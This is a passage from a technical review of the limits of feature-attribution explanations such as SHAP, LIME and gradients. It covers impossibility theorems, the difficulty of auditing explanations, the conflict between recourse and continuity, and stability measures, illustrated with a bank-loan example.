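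Marginal masking with many background customers uses more predictions, but except for those in the overall average, they are all for inputs that share at least one value with the applicant. Günther and colleagues use this to prove that SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put each of the n random inputs in its own box, small enough that no point in it shares a value with the applicant. The boxes cover almost none of the data, so the average prediction can stay at the level the SHAP scores require. The tree can therefore fit any labels on these inputs without changing the applicant's explanation.

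The result also holds for models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though SHAP describes such models perfectly at the explained input. Each score is the output of that feature's tree minus the tree's average output. A score can therefore be correct without being informative in this sense, since the applicant learns exactly how much her income of 50,000 dollars contributed but not how much 50,010 would have contributed.

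Limiting a decision tree's depth makes a SHAP score at one point informative about the tree's output at other points. Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its outputs lie between −1 and 1. It predicts 1 at x = 0.1, where the feature has a SHAP score of 0.5, so the average prediction must be 0.5. If the model is a tree with a single split, its output at x = 0.5 must be either 1 or a number between 0 and 0.44. Without the score, it could be anything from −1 to 1. But with a second level of splits, the tree can put x = 0.5 in a separate narrow interval, output −1 there and still have an average of 0.5.

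Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for trees of any fixed maximum depth K, given enough random inputs. Their proof uses at least 2^K inputs, one for each possible leaf. This means at least 8 inputs for a depth of 3 and about a million for a depth of 20, so the result guarantees little in practice for deep trees.

Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models, because marginal masking also uses the model's outputs on inputs outside the data. Günther and colleagues prove this for a model that is constant on each cell of a known grid, when its two features are always equal and its average prediction is known to be zero.

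### Conditions that make explanations informative

For gradients, Günther and colleagues need a limit β on how fast the gradient changes as well as a limit on the model's slope, because a limited slope can still reverse over a tiny distance. The gradient then predicts the output at a distance h from the input to within βh²/2. At h = 0.1, the error is at most 0.01 if β = 2, but the bound rises to 10 if β = 2,000, which is useless for a probability because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

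The gradient counts as informative in both cases because the definition only requires the complexity to fall, however slightly. The negative results are therefore much stronger than the positive ones. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation provides or say how small β must be for practical use.

The bank could add information to the explanation instead of restricting the model. It could state a radius r and a constant δ, and guarantee that the explanations of any two inputs within this radius differ by at most δ times their distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured a ratio of this kind, but the bank would have to guarantee a limit on it. With this guarantee, gradients become informative for all differentiable models with a limited slope.

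A rule can also state the region in which it holds. In the bank's tree, every customer with less than 10,000 dollars in the account and an income below 55,000 has a risk of 0.9. This rule covers both applicants, so the bank could give them the same explanation. Günther and colleagues show that a rule without exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. A rule that holds for 99 percent of the customers it covers is not informative for such trees, because a deep enough tree could place the exceptions anywhere, including right next to the applicant.

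| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| Gradient with guaranteed local stability | | Differentiable functions with a limit on the slope |
| SHAP with marginal masking | Trees of any depth | Trees with a maximum depth |
| Rule with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees with a maximum depth |
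| Rule without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |

The stated region has to be verified. For a tree with four leaves, the bank can do this by inspecting the tree. For an arbitrary black box, no finite number of test runs can prove the region correct, because an exception could lie between two tested inputs. The certificates for smoothed models avoid this problem, but they cover only which features are selected, not their scores.

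### Opposite models with the same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature's score can be used to answer simple questions, such as whether raising the feature would raise the model's output. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is the property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

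The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that some background data lie outside the interval the question is about. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside this interval with straight pieces outside it, which neural networks with ReLU units easily satisfy.

For example, suppose a model has one feature, x, the background data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we want to explain the output at x = 0.1. The model f(x) = x outputs 0.1 there and averages 0 over the background data, so its SHAP score is 0.1. A second model follows −x up to x = 0.3 and then falls more steeply, with a slope of −2.63. It outputs −0.1 at the input and averages −0.2, so its score is also 0.1. Nobody could tell from the score which model is in use, even though the first rises everywhere and the second falls everywhere.

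Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any score and any two kinds of local behaviour. They state the consequence in terms from statistical testing. Suppose a rule turns the score into an answer, "rising" or "falling". Its specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the rising model on which it does worst, and its sensitivity is the same worst-case probability for falling models. The theorem shows that the two can never add up to more than 1, a total already reached by flipping a coin (0.5 and 0.5) or always answering "falling" (0 and 1).

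Here, "no better than random guessing" means that no rule has a better guarantee than guessing across all the models in the set. A rule may still be right most of the time on the models that people train in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the risk with a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials. The study took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how the treatment affects survival. According to the theorem, a score of zero is compatible with any local effect, so the scores alone can't justify that conclusion.

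They also try to show that errors are common for very simple models. They consider functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and state that SHAP gets the sign of the local slope wrong at least a quarter of the time. They require the background average of xⁿ to lie between 1/2 and 1, but this does not seem to be enough to guarantee that rate. With n = 2 and an average x² of 0.6, the error rate is 30 percent if the average of x is 0, but only 8 percent if it is 0.7.

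*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as one about complex functions with many linear pieces, but the theorem doesn't require much complexity, since the falling model above has only one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a separate limit for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and its remedy is to score groups of features together.

### Tests on trained networks

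Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, then checked this by changing the feature by up to a tenth of its range. In a second task, they used the size of the score to judge whether the output reacted to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

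SHAP would have failed the first task even on a linear model. If a feature has a coefficient of 2 and an average of 0, its score is 2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1, although raising the feature increases the output in both cases. A user who divided the score by the feature's signed difference from its average would get the right answer. The result is therefore better evidence that people shouldn't read SHAP scores as slopes than that the scores contain no information about slopes.

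The same effect probably explains why Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average. Inputs can't lie below the minimum, so the sign of the score is less likely to mislead.

LIME and plain gradients estimate slopes, and on some tabular tasks they did much better than chance. On images, all the methods performed close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks had learned fairly simple functions, which would fit the view that explanations work best when the model is simple.

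For a specific question, they recommend running the model repeatedly near the input instead of interpreting scores. Suppose a model has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and we want to know whether its output changes by more than 0.01 when one feature changes by up to 0.05. By their formula, five runs give a 92 percent chance of detecting such a change. If ten features can change together, a chance of over 90 percent requires roughly 20,000 runs. The method needs a known Lipschitz constant, so no number of runs guarantees finding a narrow step in the bank's tree.

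### Checking explanations without access to the model

Customers could try to check a bank's explanations by pooling the ones they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many explanations they would need. In the paper's setting, every customer receives a yes-or-no decision, a simple classifier that is supposed to explain it, and the region in which this classifier should match the model. The auditor can't run the model, so the only way to test an explanation is to find other customers in its region and check whether the simple classifier predicts their decisions correctly.

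The number of customers an audit needs depends mainly on λ, the share of customers in the smallest region. Every auditing procedure fails at least a third of the time on some models and explanations unless it has data from at least roughly 1/λ customers. For example, if each region covers 0.01 percent of customers, an auditor with 10,000 records will find only about one other customer in each region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that works with a number of customers proportional to 1/λ, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

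The regions can be extremely small even if the model is easy to describe. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or has a region that covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with ten features and one in 69 trillion with 30.

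The framework doesn't cover SHAP, because it is unclear which region a SHAP score describes. Han and colleagues treat KernelSHAP as a local approximation, but its neighbourhood consists of masked copies of the input, so other customers' decisions would be of little use for checking a KernelSHAP explanation.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) provides estimators and sample sizes for testing an explanation method from data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that this approach compares only cases with identical explanations, checking whether their predictions are also identical. This works when the explanation is a rule that covers thousands of customers, but hardly any two customers have exactly the same SHAP scores.

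An auditor who can run the model has a much easier task, because 150 random cases from one region are enough to estimate the explanation's error rate to within 0.1 with 90 percent confidence, however small the region is. These cases need to be realistic, though, so the problem of unrealistic inputs returns. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that only a third party with such access could audit explanations of high-dimensional models. They add that passing the audit would be necessary for trust but not sufficient, since an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead.

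### Are trained models more regular than the theorems assume?

The negative results concern very large sets of possible models, or the worst model in a set, but a trained model is not an arbitrary member of such a set. For example, a tree fitted to 1,000 customer records has at most 1,000 leaves, so it can't put a separate box around every possible customer. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) makes a similar point about neural networks, because gradient descent tends to select relatively simple functions. Günther and colleagues themselves mention accurate image classifiers with low curvature.

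But regularity helps an applicant interpret her scores only if she knows about it, so someone has to measure it or guarantee it. Li, Nagarajan and two co-authors propose a suitable measure in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020). They take the explanation of one input x′ and test how well it predicts the model's output at a neighbour x:

$$\mathrm{MNF}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(g_{x'}(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]$$

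Here g is the simple function that explains x′, and N is a distribution of neighbours around x. MNF stands for mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, and despite the name, lower values are better. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, neighbours differ by normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each explanation is the model's tangent. MNF is then 0.0003 for the smooth model x². For the step model, whose tangents are all flat, it is 0.04, because 4 percent of pairs lie on opposite sides of the jump.

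Li et al. bound a model's error on unseen data by the sum of its training error, MNF and a term that measures the complexity of all the explanations together. This last term contains a factor ρ, which is 1 if all the neighbourhoods coincide and √m if none of the m training points' neighbourhoods overlap. If local explanations are accurate over large, overlapping neighbourhoods, the model must be fairly simple, and its accuracy should carry over to new data. If accurate explanations require tiny neighbourhoods, ρ approaches √m and the bound becomes useless.

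A second bound limits how much worse explanations can be on unseen cases when a method fits them to a fixed dataset, as DLIME does. Standard LIME doesn't have this problem because it draws new perturbations for every input. In experiments with neural networks on several regression datasets, wider neighbourhoods generally reduced the gap between the explanations' accuracy on training and new data, but also made the explanations fit less well.

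In those experiments, ρ grew only as m^0.2 at a neighbourhood width that still gave a reasonable fit. With 1,000 training points, ρ is about 4, compared with a maximum of 32. But the full bound also contains a factor of ln m + 1, so with ρ = m^0.2 the complexity term falls by only about 60 percent as m goes from 1,000 to 100,000. Nagarajan and Li also say that the bounds become prohibitively large for high-dimensional data.

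These results are a partial answer to Günther and colleagues. They show that local explanations can apply to other cases, and that a bank with a modest number of features could test whether its own explanations do. But MNF is an average over all customers. In the step example, all the errors occur close to the jump, so an explanation may still be wrong for an applicant near it even when the average is low.

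One could also object that an explanation only has to justify a single decision, not reveal anything about other inputs. Günther and colleagues reply that LIME and SHAP run the model on other inputs, so the scores and the model's behaviour on those inputs necessarily constrain each other. An applicant who plans to save more money and reapply will also have a different input next time, so the information about other inputs matters most to her.

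### What this could mean for Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that LIME, SHAP and similar methods could satisfy it in their current form. In their view, the developer would also have to guarantee that the model is simple, or that the explanation is stable in a stated neighbourhood. Otherwise, the person affected could conclude nothing concrete from it.

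This conclusion goes further than the theorems because it assumes that an explanation is legally adequate only if it reveals something about the model beyond the person's own case. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation of such laws is still debated. Under their standard, the bank could give both applicants the rule that covers them, but SHAP scores alone would not be enough. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg add that an explanation required by law is useless if nobody can verify it. For a model with many features, verification would require giving an independent auditor access to the model itself.

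## Whether a changing explanation is an error or a correct report

The bank's tree gives both applicants a risk of 0.9, but SHAP with the single reference customer attributes one applicant's risk to income and the other's to balance. This difference is correct, because the same increase in savings can lower one applicant's risk without changing the other's. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.5, and both applicants save another 6,000 dollars and reapply. The second applicant, who earns 50,400 dollars, now has a risk of 0.2 and gets his loan. The first, who earns 50,000 dollars, still has a risk of 0.9.

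Whether a change in scores is a fault therefore depends partly on what someone wants from the explanation.

### When scores should change

A program that gives every applicant 0.5 for income and 0.2 for balance is perfectly stable but uninformative. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) tested a program of this kind, called Fake-CAM, in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*. Fake-CAM highlights the whole of every image except one corner, and its instability was 0.00 by the usual Lipschitz measure.

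Someone debugging a model needs to see where its output jumps. If the bank's engineers compare the two applicants' SHAP scores, they can trace the difference to the step at 50,200 dollars and check whether data from real customers justifies it. An explanation that changed smoothly around that income would hide the step from the engineers, who are best placed to remove it.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that an explanation should describe how the model behaves, and so should differ between inputs on which the model behaves differently. They illustrate this with a small neural network trained on points arranged in circles. Some slightly altered inputs kept their predicted class, but the network's internal representations of them were far from that of the original input and close to those of the other class.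 *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) also warns that the common notion of stability assumes a smooth model and can be problematic when the model is not smooth.

### When stability matters more

A medical researcher may use a forest of decision trees to learn how blood pressure affects the risk of a stroke. If the score for blood pressure changes sharply between readings of 139 and 140, that is probably because several trees happened to split there, so the researcher has learned more about the training sample than about strokes. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) say that a weather forecasting system becomes less dependable if routine variations in the data change its explanations while the forecast stays much the same.

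Steadier scores don't necessarily describe strokes better, though. C-LIME's noise-free score is the gradient of a blurred copy of the model, so widening its window means explaining a smoother model. This helps the researcher only if the smoother model describes patients better, which can be tested by comparing the two models' predictions for new patients. If the smoother model predicts better, it would make sense to use it for the predictions too.

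The other common reason for wanting stability is fairness, since people in nearly the same position should get nearly the same explanation. Giving the two applicants identical reasons, however, would hide that the tree treats them differently once they have saved more. If the bank wants to treat them alike, it has to change the tree. The argument for stability is stronger when the input is uncertain, such as a rounded income, because scores computed for exactly 50,000 dollars then suggest more precision than the data have.

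### Why advice on changing a decision cannot always be continuous

Fairness and usefulness can also conflict when the model is perfectly smooth. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. Recourse means being able to get a different decision by changing one's own data. Their definition of an explanation that provides it has three ingredients:

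- The reach δ is the greatest distance by which a person can change their input x.
- The utility u(x, y) is what the person gains by moving from x to y, and τ is the smallest gain that satisfies them.
- The set T(x) contains every input y within reach for which u(x, y) ≥ τ. It can also exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if, wherever T(x) isn't empty,

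$$\phi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x)$$

The scores, treated as a vector, must point from the person's input toward at least one satisfactory alternative. The vector's length doesn't matter, and if no satisfactory alternative is within reach, any scores are allowed. For robustness, Fokkema and his co-authors require only that φ be continuous, which is a weaker condition than having a finite Lipschitz constant.

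Even these modest requirements can be incompatible. The theorem assumes that the utility depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and that some change of output would satisfy a person who isn't already satisfied. Under these assumptions, for any reach and utility, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

The model f(x) = x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

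1. Moving left by 2 changes the output by (x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x. This is at least 1 when x is 0.75 or less.
2. By symmetry, moving right works when x is −0.75 or more.
3. The score must therefore be negative below −0.75, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.75, where only moving right works.
4. A continuous score has to pass through zero somewhere in between. But a person there could succeed by moving either way, and a score of zero points in neither direction.

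For the model x², SmoothGrad's score is 2x, which is continuous but fails at x = 0. Smoothing the model would not help, because x² has no jump or kink.

Van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card provide a simplified example. A program uses two features, the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts the picture if their squared difference is large enough. On 53 greyscale pictures, a threshold of about 5,961, or a difference of 77 levels, perfectly separated the acceptable pictures from the rest. Suppose a user can change the brightness difference by up to 100 levels, for instance by moving each feature by 50.

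| The person, compared with the background | Lighten the person and darken the background | Darken the person and lighten the background |
|---|---|---|
| 40 levels lighter | Works, needs 37 | Out of reach, needs 117 |
| Equally bright | Works, needs 77 | Works, needs 77 |
| 40 levels darker | Out of reach, needs 117 | Works, needs 37 |

As the person gets darker, the advice has to switch from the first option to the second. If it changed continuously, it would at some point leave the contrast unchanged. Fokkema and colleagues applied existing methods to a rejected picture in which the two parts were equally bright. The gradient methods returned zeros. LIME, given a labeling of which pixels belonged to the person, assigned a uniform large positive value to the whole picture, and SHAP assigned a uniform tiny negative one. Following any of these explanations would leave the contrast unchanged.

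The conflict in this example depends on how much the user can change the difference in brightness between the person and the background. If the user could change it by 154 levels or more, lightening the person and darkening the background would work for every rejected picture, so giving everybody the same advice would be both stable and useful.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity first, because the purpose of recourse is to help people change a decision. They also discuss several ways to keep some continuity.

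One option is to recommend the nearest acceptable input and tolerate the jumps. The jumps occur only where two acceptable inputs tie for nearest, and for a fixed acceptable region such points have zero volume. But people with similar inputs on opposite sides of a jump will still get different advice.

Another is to use a model whose accepted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the region. The nearest accepted input is then always unique and moves continuously. The theorem for this case assumes a continuous model, but only to ensure that the accepted region includes its border. The bank's tree has jumps but still qualifies, because it accepts exactly the customers with an income of at least 50,200 dollars and a balance of at least 10,000. The first applicant needs 200 dollars more in income and 6,000 more in the account, and the second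 needs only the 6,000. This advice is nearly the same for both, whereas their SHAP scores are far apart. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the jump in SHAP's scores here, since continuous advice was available.

A bank can also explain the decision using different features, such as contrast. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected photograph, although the user still has to decide how to do it.

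An explanation can also list all the options instead of choosing one. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that continuity is easier to achieve for such lists, but a list still jumps if it strictly limits how much the user can change. When the person is 23 levels lighter than the background, both options are within the limit of 100 levels. At 24 levels lighter, darkening the person would take 101 levels, so that option disappears. If the list also includes options beyond the limit and gives the size of each change, it goes from "54 or 100" to "53 or 101", so each number changes by only one level.

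It is less clear how often the conflict arises in practice. Fokkema and colleagues expect it for most models beyond the simplest, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with an added quadratic feature. They prove that for every reach there are models in which the conflict arises, but they don't measure how many real applicants are affected. The theorem also doesn't show that an unstable explanation gives good advice, since a method can fail both requirements.

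### Measuring change in relation to the model

A Lipschitz score penalises every change in an explanation, including those that the model justifies. A catalogue of measures from the German research centre DFKI lists some that reduce this problem by comparing only neighbours with the same prediction or similar outputs. The two loan applicants have equal predictions, so these measures would still compare them and penalise the difference between their explanations.

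Agarwal and colleagues propose three measures of relative stability. The first, relative input stability, divides the percentage change in the scores by the percentage change in the input:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability instead divides by the percentage change in a network's internal representation, and relative output stability divides by the change in its raw output. High values of all three measures mean unstable explanations.

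For the applicants, income's score falls by 70 percent and balance's rises by 175 percent, a combined change of 1.89. Their inputs differ by 0.8 percent, so the pair's relative input stability is 236. The model's outputs for the pair are equal, so the denominator of relative output stability is just ε. The result is 189 if ε is 0.01 and almost 19,000 if ε is 0.0001, so it depends on a constant unrelated to the bank. An explanation that never changes scores a perfect 0 on all three measures because the numerator is zero.

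Agarwal and colleagues compared explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on the German Credit, COMPAS and Adult datasets. For each dataset and model, they took 100 test cases, made 50 perturbations of each and explained all of them. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, by 12.7 percent on average. One would expect this because SmoothGrad averages gradients over a neighbourhood. The comparison doesn't show how well SmoothGrad's scores described the models.

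Xu-Darme and colleagues deal with the constant explanation more directly. Their measure, Local Surrogate Stability (LSS), treats the scores at each input as the slopes of a flat surface that passes through the model's output there. For two inputs x and x′ with midpoint m, the surfaces are

$$E_x(z)=\phi(x)\cdot(z-x)+f(x)$$

and LSS is the largest value of |Eₓ(m) − Eₓ′(m)| / ‖x − x′‖ over the neighbours x′. Explanations may change as much as the model requires, as long as the two surfaces agree halfway between the inputs.

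The table compares this measure with the plain Lipschitz ratio for single pairs of inputs.

| Model | Inputs | Explanation | Lipschitz ratio | LSS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 and 1.1 | Exact slope | 2 | 0 |
| x² | 1 and 1.1 | Always zero | 0 | 2.1 |
| Absolute value of x | −0.05 and 0.05 | Exact slope | 20 | 0 |
| Step from 0 to 1 at zero | −0.005 and 0.005 | Exact slope | 0 | 100 |

On x², the Lipschitz ratio gives the useless explanation a better score than the correct one, while LSS ranks them the other way round. LSS also doesn't penalize the abrupt change of slope at a kink. It is of little use at a jump, because no reasonable pair of lines can meet in the middle of one. On the last pair, C-LIME with a window of 0.1 would score 96, hardly better than the 100 for slopes of zero. LSS is therefore poorly suited to evaluating explanations of forests.

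SHAP scores are also unsuitable unless converted to slopes. For the model 2x with an average input of 0, the correct SHAP scores at 3 and 3.1 are 6 and 6.2. Treating these scores as slopes gives an LSS ratio of 4.1, even though the model is a straight line. Using the true slope of 2 gives a ratio of 0.

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested LSS on explanations of an image classifier, using 50 photographs and 50 slightly altered copies of each. Fake-CAM had a perfect Lipschitz score but the worst LSS of all the methods, at 3.70 for random changes and 3.18 for changes chosen to lower the classifier's output. These LSS scores are partly due to the size of Fake-CAM's values. A second fixed map, which highlights only the centre of every picture, scored 0.61 and 1.42 respectively.

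LSS may also be too coarse to rank reasonable methods. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) applied both measures to seven methods for explaining vision transformers. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the Lipschitz scores ranged from 1.76 to 13.51, while the LSS scores ranged only from 0.0019 to 0.005, with four of the seven methods at 0.0019. The model's behavior may justify most of the differences in the Lipschitz scores, or LSS may have missed them.

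*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) instead combines a stability factor and a sensitivity factor into a single score.

### Finding the cause with the model held fixed

None of these scores identifies why an explanation is unstable, and finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) separates stability over repeated runs at one input from regularity, which it defines as explanations changing smoothly between inputs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* adds that artificial neighbours should resemble real data, because unrealistic ones make explanations look less robust than they are.

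The following sequence keeps the model fixed throughout. Each step removes a source of variation that would confuse the next one.

1. **Repeat the explanation at one input with new random seeds.** The model, input and settings are the same, so any differences are rerun variance.
2. **Increase the number of samples.** Sampling noise should roughly halve each time the number quadruples. If it doesn't, the samples may be missing a rare but important region, such as the far side of a jump.
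3. **Vary the settings, with enough samples to keep noise low.** For LIME these are mainly the kernel width and the bins, and for SHAP the background data and the type of masking. Differences here are setting sensitivity.
4. **Compute exact Shapley values where possible.** This is feasible for trees and for models with few features. A gap between the exact scores and the earlier estimates comes from the estimation, and whatever instability remains belongs to the value function.
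5. **Compare neighbours, using the same settings and exact scores or many samples.** The remaining differences are input sensitivity. Looking up which value v(S) changed shows where in the input space the model caused them.

Suppose the bank explains its tree using SHAP with marginal masking and draws 25 background customers at random for each explanation. Sixty percent of its customers have at least 10,000 dollars in the account. Half of all customers earn less than 50,200 dollars, the other half earn 55,000 or more, and income is independent of balance.

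In the first step, the bank explains the first applicant's prediction repeatedly. Her income score averages 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.044, so most runs give between 0.12 and 0.30. In the second step, the standard deviation falls to 0.022 with 100 background customers and to 0.004 with 2,500, so this variation was sampling noise.

For the third step, the bank tries three sets of background data. The scores in the table are free of sampling noise.

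| Background customers | First applicant: income, balance | Second applicant: income, balance |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 0.21, 0.06 | 0.00, 0.27 |
| Only those the bank would accept | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.55 |
| Only those with less than 10,000 dollars | 0.15, 0.00 | 0.15, 0.00 |

The first applicant's income score ranges from 0.15 to 0.50 across the three rows, far more than it varied between runs. Each row measures something different because it compares her with different people, so the bank has to decide which comparison it wants.

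The bank could run the same test on LIME's width. C-LIME with a window of 1,000 dollars for both features gives the first applicant scores of almost zero. With a window of 5,000 dollars, the model's risk falls by 0.096 for every 5,000 dollars of income and by 0.057 for every 5,000 dollars in the account. The figures for the second applicant are 0.101 and 0.060. The wider window therefore gives the two neighbours similar explanations, but it also blurs the step that separates them.

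The fourth step is easy with two features because the bank can evaluate all four subsets, using every customer as background, and get the first row of the table exactly. With 30 features, it would use TreeSHAP to avoid sampling subsets.

In the fifth step, the first row shows income scores of 0.21 and 0.00 for two people whose incomes differ by 400 dollars. No noise is left, so the difference is due to input sensitivity. Of the four values, only the one for "income only" differs, at 0.90 and 0.48, and the bank can trace this difference to the model's step at 50,200 dollars. Since no customer in this example earns between 50,200 and 55,000 dollars, the bank should also ask whether the data justify putting the model's step there.

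If the bank had started with the fifth step, using 25 random customers for each applicant, the difference of 0.21 would have had a standard error of 0.066. Using the same 25 customers for both applicants would have reduced the standard error to 0.034. The conclusion would probably have been right with a difference of 0.21, but it could easily have been wrong with a difference of 0.05.

### Two stability scores from 2026

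Two recent proposals try to summarise stability in a single number. In February, Sengupta and colleagues introduced the Explanation Reliability Index, or ERI:

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

Here Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small random changes. It measures the typical change, while a Lipschitz score measures the worst one. Separate versions of the index cover noise in the input, redundant features, retrained models, shifts in the data and successive moments in a time series. These versions correspond to a set of requirements. For example, recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit shouldn't change which factor counts as important.

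Sengupta and colleagues applied the index to brain recordings, human movement data, Norwegian electricity demand and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They report that SHAP and gradient methods were often unreliable and that measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information, did consistently better. But mutual information describes how strongly a feature and the output are related across a whole dataset, so it is expected to change little when one input does. As they note, it doesn't explain individual predictions.

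The index also depends on units. In the invented example, the applicants' lists of scores are 0.30 apart, and a change of this size gives an ERI of 0.77. If the bank expresses risk in percentage points, the distance becomes 29.7 and the ERI drops to 0.03. Methods can therefore be meaningfully compared only if their scores are on a common scale. A constant explanation gets a perfect 1 on any scale. Sengupta and colleagues say the index should complement measures of faithfulness, not replace them.

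In August, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) proposed a narrower measure in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. It concerns only rerun variance. They run a method many times on one input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and measure how far the distributions of different features overlap. The distance between two distributions p and q is

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

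which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if the k highest-ranked features are all at least 0.9 apart by this measure. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, this means that their averages must differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. If scores vary by 0.05 between runs, two features need a gap of about 0.13.

The experiments used four tabular datasets, with 50 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. The table shows how often SHAP's k matched or beat LIME's, and vice versa, when explaining a random forest. The two figures can add up to more than 100 percent because ties count for both methods.

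| Dataset | SHAP at least as stable as LIME | LIME at least as stable as SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart Disease | 74% | 36% |
| Mobile | 96% | 16% |

On Churn and Diabetes, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run, and results for three other kinds of model were similar. These figures show that SHAP produced more repeatable rankings than LIME with the same background data and sample setting. They don't measure stability across neighbouring inputs, where SHAP may be less stable than LIME.

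Conti and colleagues show by argument that a completely unfaithful method can achieve the highest possible k. A program that always returns the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1, whatever the model and the input, does so because its score distributions never overlap. A faithful method with a little sampling noise, however, will get a low k if two features really are almost equally important. In the paper's tests with artificial scores, k fell as more features shared the same range of importance.

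### Variation across retrained models

All of this assumes one fixed model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads study how retraining a model with a different random seed affects SHAP rankings. They use global rankings, which are based on the average size of each feature's scores over many cases, so their results don't measure how much the explanation of a single prediction varies.

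They report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets and consider this a lower bound because their survey had limited power to detect instability. In their example of a credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and each could rank as the most important feature in about half of 20 retrainings.

Their theorem says that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

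- It is faithful, so it reflects what each trained model does.
- It is stable, so it stays the same after retraining.
- It is complete, so it puts every pair of features in order.

The proof starts from the fact that some equally good models rely more on the first feature and others more on the second. A faithful ranking has to match each model, so it changes between them. A ranking that never changes is either wrong about some of the models or declares a tie, which makes it incomplete. For gradient boosting, an idealised calculation suggests that the feature chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. With ρ = 0.8, the ratio is about 2.8, even though the feature may have been chosen first by chance.

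Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. This guards against logical mistakes, but it can't show that the assumptions hold for real models. One such assumption is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often a tree uses it.

They propose averaging the importance scores of several models and reporting ties where the differences are too small. This requires about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference between two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. With σ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.02, that is 17 models. They recommend at least 25, which in their experience brings the share of reversed rankings below 1 percent.

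In the test sequence above, a difference that remains after the second step points to the settings or the model's behaviour. After retraining, the model is different, so even exact explanations of the two versions may have to differ. An applicant refused by one model learns little from the average of 25, because her model may hardly use the feature that ranks first overall. Averaging the signed SHAP scores for her case would exactly explain the 25 models' average prediction, since Shapley values are linear in the model. That would explain her refusal only if the bank based its decision on that average prediction.
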